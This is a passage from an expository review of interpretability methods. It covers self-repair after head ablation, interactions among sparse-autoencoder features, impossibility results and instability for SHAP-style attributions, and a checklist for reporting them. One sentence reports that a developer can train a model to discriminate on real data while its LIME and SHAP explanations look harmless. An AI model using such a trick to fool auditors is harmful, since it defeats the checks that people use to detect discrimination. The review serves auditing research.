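| Head removed | 1 | 0 |
| Other component removed | 1 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | −0.7 |

In both cases, removing the head lowers the logit by less than the 1 it was adding, and the interaction is negative. But only the backup can do the head's job. Removing only the other component distinguishes the two cases, because the logit stays the same if that component is a backup and rises if it is an opponent.

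*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair is often opposition that was already present before the ablation. In the name circuit of GPT-2 small, all seven heads that fitted its account of how later heads respond to an ablation were opponents. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds a larger role for backups in GPT-2 XL, a bigger model of the same family. After an ablation of ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, later changes restored 0.97 logits, of which the paper credits 0.51 to backups. But the 0.51 is the net change across all components except the ablated heads and a known set of opponents, so it may include neurons that merely opposed the answer less.

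Some self-repair comes only from the rescaling of the running total before the logits, without any response from later heads or neurons. Removing a head usually makes this total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Suppose the head supplied 1 out of a logit of 10, and the rest grows by 2 percent. The logit falls to 9 × 1.02 = 9.18, a loss of 0.82 instead of 1, so the model appears to have repaired 18 percent of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 percent of self-repair, though they consider this figure rough.

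This rescaling is a side effect of the ablation, and its size depends on the value that replaces the ablated output. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The rescaling enlarged the other components' contributions in 91 percent of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, and in every case when they replaced it with zero. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the scale fixed during the experiment.

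Even with the scale fixed, later heads and neurons may respond strangely to values they would never receive in normal use. A better test is to make the component slightly stronger or weaker instead of removing it. If later components offset even these small changes, the compensation is part of how the model normally works, but if they respond only to complete removal, it may be a product of the ablation.

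In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed that in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer has just written, even with nothing ablated. The cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exact opposites and 0 means unrelated directions. When they scaled one layer's output to between zero and twice its normal size, the next layer's opposition rose and fell roughly in proportion, including for small changes. This is good evidence that opposition is a real mechanism, at least between neighbouring layers.

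The evidence on backups is less clear. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's output completely, the next layer often began to push in the direction of the missing output. But complete removal is the most unnatural setting in the experiment, and they acknowledge that it may produce a different effect. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2, which is one of the two model families where neighbouring layers don't oppose each other in this way.

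Rushing and Nanda offer more direct evidence about those heads. They found that some of the backups copy names on ordinary text without any ablation, so ablation doesn't create the ability. They suggest that several heads can respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the earliest one usually copies the name and cancels the signal. Backups would then be a by-product of how the model divides its work, and no special repair mechanism would be needed to explain them.

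### Interactions among sparse features

Many researchers now work with features instead of heads. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal values as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. The features add up by design, but their effects on the model's answer may not, because later layers can combine them non-additively.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how closely the effects of removing features add up in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed 384 random combinations of them and recorded the model's response. They used 256 of the combinations to estimate each feature's separate effect, then summed these effects to predict the responses to the other 128. The share of the variation that the sums don't explain measures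 the interaction.

For comparison, if each cause is present half the time, an AND or an OR of two causes scores 33 percent, an AND of three scores 57 percent, and an exclusive-or scores 100 percent. Even strong interactions can therefore leave much for separate effects to explain.

Ma and colleagues found some interaction in every setting, but often very little. The typical interaction score was about 2 percent for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B. Across six tasks in each of the three models, predictions based on each feature's separate effect ranked the unseen combinations in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of features raised this to 0.996.

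The result was very different when they added features to steer a model. They took 16 published steering features for Llama-3.1 8B and measured how 1,024 combinations affected its answers to 1,400 difficult exam questions. Adding up the features' separate effects left 64 percent of the variation unexplained, and including a term for each pair still left 39 percent. Testing each steering feature alone would therefore give a poor idea of what several would do together.

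Attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues use to trace how features influence each other on a single prompt, can't show how common such interactions are. Their method holds attention and the rescaling fixed at the values from the original run, so the direct influences on each feature add up by construction. Their Dallas experiment shows that groups of features in a graph can depend on each other completely, but one example is little evidence about the typical case.

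### A few large interactions

Sixteen features have 65,536 possible combinations, so a full description of their joint effects could need that many numbers. Ma and colleagues' pairwise model uses only 137, and it beat models that replaced the pairs with an equal number of randomly chosen sets of three. This fits the earlier findings on words in prompts, where a small share of the interactions was enough to reproduce a model's outputs. So a network can contain important interactions and still be fairly easy to describe, provided researchers can find them.

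Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, asked which interactions networks learn. They classified the interaction between two inputs by its order, meaning how many other inputs are present when the two are tested. For two patches of a photograph, a low-order interaction is one that appears when nearly everything else is masked, and a high-order one appears when nearly everything else is visible. For each order, they computed

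strength = average over pairs of the size of (the pair's average interaction over all contexts of that order)

They found the same U-shape in networks for images, three-dimensional shapes, short texts and tables of data. Interactions were strong with almost none or almost all of the context, and weak with about half. The pattern appeared early in training and persisted.

Their explanation is that there are many more ways to choose half of the other inputs than to choose none or all of them. With 20 inputs, a pair has one context in which all the others are missing and 48,620 in which exactly nine are present. If each context pushes the network's weights in an unrelated direction, the pushes largely cancel out. Deng and colleagues proved that the strength of the learning signal for order m is then

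signal = constant × (n − m − 1) ÷ √(number of contexts of that order)

where n is the number of inputs. For 20 inputs, the signal in the middle is about 1/420 of the signal at the lowest order, while at the highest order it is 1/19. The proof assumes that the pushes average zero over pairs and contexts. To match the measured curves, Deng and colleagues also had to replace n with a much smaller number, which they justify by saying that networks learn redundant features.

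The measured dip may instead come from averaging. The formula for strength averages a pair's interaction over contexts before taking the absolute value, so large interactions with opposite signs cancel out, and the middle orders have the most contexts to average over. The dip therefore shows that middle-order interactions are inconsistent across contexts, but not that each one is small. Deng and colleagues also divide every strength by the average for all orders, so their curves can't show how much interaction a network contains overall.

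Adding a term to the training objective changed the pattern of interactions. In a test on census data, five-layer networks were given inputs altered to cause mistakes. A network trained to avoid high-order interactions was right 42 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for an ordinary network and 7 percent for one trained to avoid low-order interactions. In the experiments on fitting and generalisation, networks with very different patterns reached similar accuracy on ordinary test data, so the task alone doesn't determine which interactions a network learns.

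### Interactions over time in a robot

A robot's inputs can also interact across time, because an early mistake changes what its cameras see later. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) studied OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm, on 30 simulated tasks. The model receives pictures from two cameras (one on the robot's wrist), readings of the arm's position and a written instruction. Kim and Park divided each task into three to six phases and treated each type of input in each phase as one block. They removed a block by replacing it with an average value or, for the written instruction, with empty text. They then ran the simulation to the end to see whether the robot succeeded.

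They measured the interaction between blocks from different phases in 32 contexts, each a different combination of other blocks present. They then selected some pairs and measured them again in 32 new contexts, because pairs chosen for extreme results will look less extreme when retested if chance produced those results.

| Pairs selected as | Number of pairs | Average interaction on retest, in points of success rate | 95% interval |
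|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 52 | +18.2 | 13.6 to 22.6 |
| Redundant | 38 | −6.6 | −10.6 to −2.9 |
| Close to zero | 60 | +0.6 | −0.9 to 2.1 |

The strongest complementary pair was the wrist camera early in the task and the position readings later. Redundancy was weaker and less consistent across contexts, although about 31 percent of all pairs had a negative interaction in the first round. For those pairs, the later block added 2.5 points to the success rate when the earlier one was present and 8.2 when it was missing. Kim and Park emphasise this threefold increase, but they selected these pairs because their interaction was negative, so some increase was guaranteed.

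They also asked how the robot recovers from losing an early input. In 62.5 percent of the redundant cases they examined, the later input helped the robot complete the task without returning the arm to its original path, so comparing only the movements would have missed the recovery.

These interactions affected which method worked best. Kim and Park ranked the blocks by Shapley value and by the loss from removing each one alone. Removing the top-ranked blocks did about as much damage under either ranking. When they kept only the top-ranked blocks, the Shapley ranking recovered more of the robot's success (0.104 against 0.017), although both scores are low. The results come from one model in simulation, with one successful run of each task as the reference.

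### Task, units and baseline

No single figure describes how much interaction a network contains. Even with the same models and method, Ma and colleagues found less interaction in copying text and in verb agreement than in recalling facts.

The choice of units matters at least as much. Ma and colleagues also divided the activity of the 16 features into 16 arbitrary pieces with the same total. Interaction was higher for the arbitrary pieces in all 18 comparisons, rising from about 2 percent to 12 percent for verb agreement in Mistral-7B. The model was the same throughout, so the difference came entirely from how they divided its activity.

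A better choice of units can turn an interaction into a separate effect. *PolySAE* (2026) adds terms for combinations of features to a sparse autoencoder, and finds that a feature for "coffee" and one for "star" together represent Starbucks. A single feature for Starbucks would remove that interaction. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) trains a related tool with a penalty on interactions. The penalty concentrates more of the model's performance in one dominant feature, but makes the reconstruction of the model's internal values less accurate. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the tools behind attribution graphs could similarly treat a layer's output and its correction by the next layer as one unit, but they didn't test this.

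The amount of interaction measured also depends on the baseline, including how far it is from the actual state. If a model responds smoothly, halving the changes to two features roughly halves their separate effects but cuts their interaction to about a quarter. Ma and colleagues found less interaction in eight of nine settings when they removed only half of each feature's contribution. Complete removal, which most researchers use, therefore tends to show more interaction than the small variations that occur in normal use.

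Kim and Park repeated their Shapley calculations with grey images, blurred images and noise instead of the average image. The block rankings were similar, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82, but the sizes of the credits changed. They measured interactions only with the average image, so it is unknown whether the same pairs would be complementary or redundant with another replacement.

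## Whether feature attributions can be trusted to predict what a model does

People usually read an attribution to predict something. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would change the decision. A hospital wants to know whether its X-ray program relies on a watermark. A regulator may want to know which feature matters most. One set of numbers may not be enough to answer all three questions. For the product of x = 5 and y = 6, the Shapley value is 14 for x and 15 for y. This ranks y first, even though one more unit of x would add 6 to the output and one more unit of y would add only 5.

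### The same credit for opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied the applicant's question and the hospital's. Their main theorem covers every method that meets both the adding-up condition and linearity. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

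If a model uses only one feature, the adding-up condition fixes that feature's credit at the output for the actual value minus the output for the baseline. The three invented models below predict an applicant's chance of getting a loan from income alone. The applicant earns $50,000 and the baseline is $30,000.

| | $30,000 | $49,000 | $50,000 | $51,000 | Credit to income | A small raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
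| First model | 20% | 49% | 50% | 51% | +30 points | Helps |
| Second model | 20% | 51% | 50% | 49% | +30 points | Hurts |
| Third model | 80% | 49% | 50% | 51% | −30 points | Helps |

Income receives the same credit in the first two models, although a raise helps under one and hurts under the other. The first and third models behave identically around $50,000, but income receives opposite credits in them. None of these models contains an interaction, so this failure is separate from the problem of dividing a joint effect.

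Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and gives the feature that number as its credit. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user cares about, and the class of models must be rich enough to behave one way near the actual input and another way further off, as ordinary neural networks are.

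A user who has to choose between two possible behaviours from the attribution alone is therefore not guaranteed to do better than guessing. For each behaviour, the worst case is the model with that behaviour for which the user is least likely to choose correctly. The theorem limits the sum of the user's chances of being right in the two worst cases to at most 1, which is what a coin toss achieves.

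The worst-case model may be rare, but attributions can also mislead for a substantial share of models. Suppose a model outputs a × x² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The actual input is 1, and the baseline inputs average 0 while their squares average ¾. The credit to x is then a/4 − 1, and the slope at the actual input is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between ½ and 4, which happens about 31 percent of the time.

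Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this mistake. It took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. The slope of the output at the actual input is a better guide for very small changes, because it measures their effect directly, but it can be useless for larger ones.

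### Trained networks and direct tests

Training doesn't produce arbitrary models, so real ones may be much better behaved than the theorem's worst cases. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for a linear model, methods meeting conditions like these reduce to the slope times the input, which does predict the effect of a change.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works out how simple certain models must be for explanations of their predictions to be informative. An explanation is informative if it rules out some of the ways the model could behave on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves open. SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unlimited depth. Gradients are informative about models whose output can't change or bend too sharply. These results help only users who know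 that their model is simple, which they can't learn from the attribution. The standard is also low, because an informative explanation may still not answer the user's question.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the reply on networks trained on five tabular datasets, covering subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction and recorded the output. The two tasks were to predict from the attribution whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the model was unusually sensitive to the feature.

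SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, simpler methods sometimes did much better. These included the gradient and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for slightly altered inputs. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

The results for tables are strong evidence that training alone doesn't make SHAP or integrated gradients reliable for this kind of question, because other methods could answer it for the same networks. The results for pictures are weaker evidence about SHAP in particular, since every method failed on single pixels. Defenders can also fairly object that SHAP compares an input with the whole dataset, while these tasks concern small changes around the input. That difference explains the failure, but it also means an applicant considering a small change shouldn't rely on SHAP.

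A user with a narrow question can test it directly by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than its input, and someone wants to know whether a 5 percent increase in one feature could anywhere change the output by 1 percent or more. Five evenly spaced tests will always reveal such a change. For ten pixels that might matter only in combination, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random tests are enough to detect a combined effect more than 90 percent of the time. So many are needed mostly because the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

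### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

The regulator's question about which feature matters most is hard to answer when features are collinear, meaning they tend to rise and fall together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Each can partly stand in for the other during training, so chance may decide which one the model relies on more.

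They consider rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values, and prove that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, so it agrees with the importance of the features in each model.
- It is stable, so it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
- It is complete, so it puts one feature ahead of the other in every pair. (This has nothing to do with the adding-up condition, which also goes by that name.)

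To prove this, suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces a model that relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say income. A stable ranking then puts income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second model.

Caraker and colleagues checked the argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. The impossibility result assumes only that such a pair of models exists. The full set of 305 theorems also covers numerical predictions, which rest on further assumptions about how models use collinear features. Writing these out in Lean exposed two contradictions that the team had missed.

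The numerical predictions concern how much more importance the leading feature gets than an equally useful partner. In boosted trees, each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so the feature chosen first uses up the information the two share. The predicted ratio is

importance of leading feature ÷ importance of partner = 1 ÷ (1 − correlation²)

In a random forest, the trees don't depend on each other, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. For neural networks, the ratio depends on the network's design. Lasso, a regression that drops weak features, often keeps both of two weakly correlated features when each adds information. Caraker and colleagues' prediction of an infinite ratio for lasso at any positive correlation is therefore too strong, because it relies on lasso keeping one feature and dropping the rest.

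For boosted trees, the team counted how often the trees used each feature. The prediction was far too high when the correlation was strong.

| Ratio of leading feature to partner | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Measured, trees with one split | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Measured, trees three levels deep | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
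| Measured, trees six levels deep | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |

The proofs are correct, but the assumption that the first feature absorbs all the shared information doesn't describe these trees well. The impossibility result still holds, because it requires only two models that order the features differently.

Stability, completeness and faithfulness are each worth giving up for some purposes. An explanation of a decision by a bank's current model doesn't need stability, because it doesn't matter what a retrained model would have done. Someone who wants to know which features are important in general can give up completeness by averaging importance over many retrained models and reporting close pairs as tied. Giving up faithfulness allows a fixed order for every pair, but if two features are exactly interchangeable, that order is wrong for half of the models.

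In tests on artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, the ranking of two collinear features flipped between runs 18.7 percent of the time with a single model and 3.7 percent of the time when attributions were averaged over 25 models. Close pairs can need more models. The ranking of two breast tumour measurements still flipped about 30 percent of the time with 25. Averages are also rarely exactly equal, even for interchangeable features, so researchers need a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues use a statistical test of whether the gap could be due to chance.

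### Irrelevant features with high scores

Rankings can mislead even for one fixed model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. In one of its examples, four features are each 0 or 1, and the output is 1 only if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the others are.

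| How many of the first three features are 1 | Output if the fourth is 0 | Output if the fourth is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 1 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

When all four features are 1, the output is 0. The first three features guarantee this output whatever the fourth is, and no smaller set does, so the fourth is irrelevant. Yet the fourth has the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while the others have −0.12 each.

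These scores compare the output with its average over all 16 possible inputs, which is 3/16. Knowing that the fourth feature is 1 doubles that average to 3/8, so the feature gets positive credit for pushing the output towards 1, even though the actual output is 0. Changing this feature can affect the output, but only if one of the others changes too. The Shapley value is therefore a reasonable measure of how each feature shifts the expected output, but a bad way to find out what made this output certain.

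Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, reject the defence that the positive sign is already a warning to readers, because the fourth feature is never needed to keep or change the prediction. They also checked every rule for four on-off features except the two that always give the same output, 65,534 rules in all. In 62 percent of the rules, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. An irrelevant feature had the highest score in 1.9 percent of the rules, and for only about 0.16 percent of all inputs.

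Critics can object that these are toy examples. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that similar cases exist for any larger number of features, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection by citing the vast number of counterexamples. Neither reply shows how often the problem occurs in trained models, whose rules are a very unusual subset of all possible rules.

A better defence of the Shapley value is to change what it divides. *The Explanation Game* (2025), by the same critics, proposes redefined scores meant to avoid all these counterexamples. For example, v(S) can be 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. The first three features in the table then form an AND, so each gets a third and the fourth gets zero. These scores measure how much each feature contributes to guaranteeing the prediction, but they no longer show that the fourth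 feature pushes the output towards 1.

### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods often rank the same features differently. According to Sarpong and Commey, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the features in the same order.

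Much of this disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things, as the slope and the Shapley value do. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. They then recommend comparing the methods' baselines and how they fill in missing features, and finally measuring how much each result varies because of sampling. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement about the model.

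Researchers usually test an attribution method by removing the features it credits most and checking whether the model's output drops. But the output may drop only because the altered input is unlike the training data. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model without those features. This avoids unfamiliar inputs, but if the removed features were redundant, the new model can use substitutes. A small drop may then mean that a feature was replaceable, even though the original model relied on it.

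Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues test attribution methods on cases where the right answer is known in advance. They add a shortcut to the training texts, such as a word that reveals the label, and confirm that the trained model uses it. A good attribution method should rank that word near the top. The test is fair but easy, because the word alone is enough to determine the label. Success therefore doesn't show that a method can find words that matter only in combination.

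Recent work scores attributions by how well they predict the effects of new interventions. Kang and colleagues did this with maskings of a prompt, and Ma and colleagues with features inside language models. Ma and colleagues found that adding up separate effects predicted the effects of removing features well but those of steering poorly, so a method that works for one kind of intervention can fail badly on another.

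Passing a test also gives little protection against deliberate deception. LIME and SHAP run the model on many unrealistic combinations of inputs. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can exploit this by training a model that discriminates when given real people's data but not when given those combinations, so the explanations look harmless.

### Claims that survive complementarity

Some conclusions from a Shapley value hold no matter how strongly the features interact. The table applies when the researcher used interventional SHAP and computed the values accurately.

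| Claim | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| The credits account for the whole difference from the baseline | Yes |
| A feature with nonzero credit affects the output in some combination | Yes |
| A feature with zero credit has no effect | No, because positive and negative effects can cancel out |
| Removing the feature would lower the output by its credit | Only if its interactions are negligible or happen to cancel out |
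| Increasing a feature with positive credit would raise the output | No |
| The feature with the most credit matters most | Only for that baseline and that rule for dividing credit |

The second claim is useful to the hospital. If the watermark has a credit that sampling error can't explain, the program responds to it somewhere, although perhaps only on pictures that would never occur. A credit of zero doesn't show that the program ignores the watermark. To find out whether it does, the hospital would have to alter the watermark on real X-rays and see whether the diagnosis changes.

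### What to report with an attribution

Sarpong and Commey published a checklist of ten items in July 2026 for studies that use attributions:

1. the model and the exact output being explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any changes made to the numbers for display
3. the baseline
4. how the method fills in missing features
5. the path or the sampling procedure
6. which axioms the method satisfies
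7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty
8. a check that the attribution changes when someone randomises the model's weights or its training labels
9. at least one measure of accuracy and one of stability
10. the known weaknesses of the method that may apply

The eighth item rules out some methods altogether. Guided backpropagation produces sharp pictures of what a network supposedly looked at, but the pictures stay much the same when the network's weights are randomised.

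The checklist omits the size of the interactions, which determines whether a credit can predict the effect of removing a feature. A first check that takes little compute is to compare the effect of removing several features at once with the sum of their separate effects, though this can miss interactions that cancel out. The ninth item allows several measures of accuracy, including some based on removing features, but it doesn't require testing the kind of change a reader would want to make. A report should include at least one such test, using changes that weren't used to compute the attribution.

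In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever provides an explanation should state what people can conclude from it. In their example, a rejected loan applicant learns that the bank would have approved the loan if their account balance had been $14,000 instead of $4,000. The applicant will probably assume that a larger balance would also be enough, and that $14,000 will still be enough after two years of saving. Both assumptions may be false if the model is complicated.

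Günther and colleagues propose a card that states the limits of the advice. In an example based on German credit data, the card advises the applicant to build up savings of 100 marks. It adds that any larger amount will also work, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that changing jobs could alter the decision. For SHAP, they show several explanations to reveal how stable the numbers are, and say whether strong interactions prevent readers from connecting the numbers to the prediction.

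A short report on the product of x = 5 and y = 6 could state that both inputs started at 1, that the Shapley value gives 14 to x and 15 to y, and that their interaction is 20. It should also include a new test, such as raising x from 5 to 6. Since x received a credit of 14 for rising by 4, a reader might expect a gain of 3½ per unit, but the output rises by 6.
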